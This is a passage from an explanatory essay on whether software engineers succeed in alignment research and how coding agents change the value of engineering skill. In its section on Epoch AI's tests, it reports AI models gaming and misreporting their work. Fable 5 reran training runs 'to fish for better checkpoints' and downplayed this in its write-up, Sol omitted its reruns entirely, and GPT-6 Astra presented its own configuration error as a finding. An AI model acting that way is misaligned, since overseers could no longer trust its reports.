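
### How engineers did after they were hired

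Nearly everything in these interviews and advertisements describes whom employers want, rather than how former software engineers performed once hired. An employer who asks for research taste values it, but may not have found that engineers lack it. To find out whether they do, someone would have to follow the engineers and scientists that an employer hired in the same year and see how many in each group were choosing their own research questions two or three years later. Neither MATS nor BlueDot reports a comparison like this.

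Employers' job requirements partly reflect their experience with earlier hires. Anthropic's interpretability team had worked with engineers for years before it stopped asking for research experience, and it would have been less likely to drop that requirement if engineers without research experience had generally done badly. But the team was also short of engineers, and employers often relax their requirements when they can't fill a job.

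MATS has reported that about 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. That figure doesn't separate engineers from physicists, doctoral students and other participants, and it counts people who got jobs without measuring how well they did them.

Managers have given few accounts of engineers they worked with. Shlegeris's 2019 comment on MIRI's hiring was about unusually abstract work, and Brockman's 50-50 estimate was about machine learning in general. Managers told MATS that senior engineers used AI tools better than junior ones, but this compares engineers only with each other.

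Haimes works with Apart Research, which runs its own fellowship. He said on Into AI Safety that he had met one or two MATS alumni who had very good technical skills but fell short when they had to form a hypothesis rigorously, test it and analyse the results. Sceptics expect this weakness in engineers, but Haimes did not say whether these people had been engineers, and one or two cases could easily be unrepresentative.

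Kidd answered that choosing the right people matters more than training them, and that MATS sometimes chooses wrongly. He said MATS also checks fellows' judgment halfway through the programme, when each fellow writes a research plan explaining which danger the project addresses and how the work would help. The plan affects whether the fellow can stay for an extension and what MATS tells employers who ask about the fellow. MATS could compare the plans of former software engineers with those of other fellows to see whether the engineers really were worse at this part of research.

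## Whether coding agents reduce the value of engineering skill

When Jones appealed for engineers in 2021, few people could write the code that large experiments needed. Coding agents now write most of that code at the leading companies. By June 2026, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's production code, according to *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026). *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026), an essay published by Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Both figures cover the whole company, and the amount of code is a poor measure of research progress.

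Coding agents could affect engineers who want to do alignment research in three ways. Engineers could lose their advantage, because anyone can now get code written. They could keep an advantage, but in designing systems and in directing and checking agents. Or they could gain more than anyone else, because agents let them run many more experiments and so learn research judgment sooner. Most of the evidence comes from software or machine learning in general, and only a little from alignment teams.

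### Researchers who no longer need an engineer

Favaro and Clark write that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. If so, a researcher with a good question may not need an engineer to test it. In a small example from alignment research, one person ran the scatological experiment in an afternoon, with Claude writing nearly all the code.

Anthropic's alignment staff use agents for work that a web developer might once have done for them. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, then interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent (Anthropic, 2025). Front-end development, or building the parts of software that users see, made up 7.5% of the Alignment & Safety team's use of Claude Code, the highest share of any team. Much of this work was building displays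 of data.

Agents have also made it harder for newcomers to prove themselves by replicating a paper, as Carey advised. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a paper's results when given its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost always 15 months later. Rerunning existing code is much easier than what Ziegler did, which was to rebuild a method from its description. But an employer can no longer assume that an applicant wrote the replication they submit.

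Some users think agents can already do an engineer's whole job. Latent Space tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on every practical task its writers could think of and, judging it on ordinary software work, called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

Agents did much worse when they had to find the method themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a way of improving a trained model. Epoch compared their results with a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gains on a generous reading, but it made training much slower,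 and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch adjusted for that.

Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short of its results, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text. One of the newer models, Fable 5.1, started to implement the technique but gave up after several negative experiments. This is only one machine learning task, and even newer models have come out since. Still, it suggests that an agent can be excellent at following a precise plan but much less reliable at getting a method to work, which is what Ziegler and Rahtz spent most of their time doing.

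### Directing agents and checking their work

Anthropic's staff used Claude in 59% of their work on average and thought it made them 50% more productive, but more than half said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work. They mostly gave Claude tasks whose results they could check easily, and kept high-level design for themselves. A security engineer described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way", because only someone with experience would have seen the problem. In late 2025, managers told MATS that senior engineers used these tools better than junior ones.

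These are self-reports from employees of the company that makes Claude, who did not answer anonymously. About half responded to notices on internal channels, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR has also found that experienced developers working on familiar code overestimated how much AI helped them.

The work that people keep for themselves may also shrink. In an Anthropic study, code design and planning rose from 1% of Claude Code use in February 2025 to 10% that August, and the models in use then are now more than a year old. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used to type all his code by hand but now manages a group of agents, according to Hvylya's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review. He still would not let them make complex decisions about architecture.

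As agents do more, people have trouble keeping up with their output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to show what the agents were doing, which is a natural job for a software engineer. But junior technical positions also made up a smaller share of the company's hiring, and hiring managers were putting more emphasis on autonomy and judgment relative to implementation. These changes favor experienced engineers who can work alone over those whose main strength is writing code.

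Whether a research team still wants an engineer could depend on how long it takes to check an agent's work. In Bailey's illustration, Bloom can produce 5 units of research a week and Bailey 1, and the project needs two weeks of Bailey's engineering. If Bailey does it, the pair produce 10 units of research in that time, all Bloom's. In a second case, an agent does the engineering, but someone has to spend three days directing it and checking the result.

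- If Bloom does the checking, he produces 7 units of research in his other seven days and Bailey produces 2 over the two weeks, for a total of 9. The team would have done better without the agent.
- If Bailey does the checking, Bloom produces 10 units and Bailey adds 1.4 in his remaining seven days, for a total of 11.4.

If checking took only an hour, Bloom could do it himself and produce about 9.9 units without Bailey, so the team would have little reason to hire Bailey for his engineering. The illustration also assumes that Bailey can check the work as well as Bloom can. That is plausible for finding bugs, but less so for judging whether the results support the conclusion.

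In Epoch's test, the models' write-ups needed both kinds of checking. Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If a method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as a way "to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out entirely. An engineer reading the logs could have found the reruns, but would have needed some statistics to see why they mattered.

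### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch has also tested whether models can do its own staff's jobs. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas including graphic design, data tools and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee would, then had one attempt at each task with no human help.

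*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

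In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A programmer could have traced the missing answers to the limit within minutes, but only if they doubted the finding enough to check.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on a test of six models, including newer ones. None met the standard for an employee on any task, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor on a task that involved analysing a data centre.

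On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These are mostly failures of research judgment. Engineers can make up for them only if they have that judgment themselves, and the sceptics doubt that writing software teaches it. The test therefore supports hiring people to direct agents, but it gives no particular reason to choose software engineers over scientists. Epoch studies trends in AI and does not do alignment research, though both kinds of work involve designing and interpreting experiments.

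Agents may also take over some of the checking. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 research agents over 12 weeks. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or correct the papers. The agents had few new ideas, but they reliably found mistakes when they ran the code. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Most of the experiments trained or examined small language models, which is close to some empirical alignment work. If agents can catch most faults in code, people will spend less time checking it and more time deciding what the agents should study.

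### More experiments and what people learn from them

Agents could help engineers develop judgment by giving them more practice. Suppose an experiment takes four days to code, one to run and one to interpret. An engineer working on one experiment at a time can finish ten in 60 working days. If an agent cuts the coding to half a day, the engineer can finish 24. But if each experiment takes ten days to run, the agent raises the number only from four to five. An engineer at a large company may have enough computing power to run several at once, while someone retraining at home probably doesn't.

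Anthropic's staff used Claude to try more things. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with it would not have happened otherwise, including exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. The pre-training team often used Claude Code to run extra experiments. One researcher had many copies of Claude try different approaches to the same problem. An engineer said that testing ideas more quickly had made learning faster too.

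Others thought they were learning less. When they tracked down a difficult bug by hand, they had to read code and documentation that was irrelevant to the bug but taught them how the system worked. Claude now took them straight to the problem. A senior engineer who had learned "the hard way" thought someone earlier in their career would have to make a deliberate effort to keep improving. Another was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but thought these colleagues got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

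These comments are mostly about learning to build software. Agents are probably worse at teaching research judgment, since Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A newcomer who asked an agent to choose between two research plans might get bad advice. Running more experiments helps only if people think about the results, and Rahtz made better progress when he ran fewer and thought for longer.

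It is also unclear whether engineers gain more from agents than scientists do. Agents let a physicist who writes poor code test good questions, but an engineer who already codes well may still not know what to test. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the 2025 study, asked people how long they had worked in software engineering and whether they mainly did research or engineering. Anthropic could therefore compare how much each group gained, but its report on the study doesn't. That comparison would also measure only how much work people got done. Finding out whether their judgment improved would require following their choice of projects over several years.

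### What alignment teams hired for in 2026

*The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, published by 80,000 Hours in January 2026, listed jobs that technical safety organisations found hard to fill, based on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS and comments from other leaders. The field lacked research managers, executives, founders, communicators and people willing to do support work such as operations. It also needed more mid-career professionals, because organisations that hand more work to AI will rely on experienced managers to check its output and coordinate teams of people and AI systems.

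The list includes no engineering jobs, whereas in 2021 Jones described engineers as the main shortage. Organisations may still have been hiring engineers, since a job can be important without being overlooked, and many software engineers were already applying. Some of them could also fill the jobs on the list. 80,000 Hours says that a great research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher and may have a background in managing projects or people, as many senior engineers do.

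Anthropic's interpretability team provides the best evidence that alignment researchers still need engineers. The team dropped its research requirement for engineers in spring 2026, and by June Claude was writing most of the company's code. Even with some of the best coding agents in the world, the team could not get enough engineering done without hiring more people.
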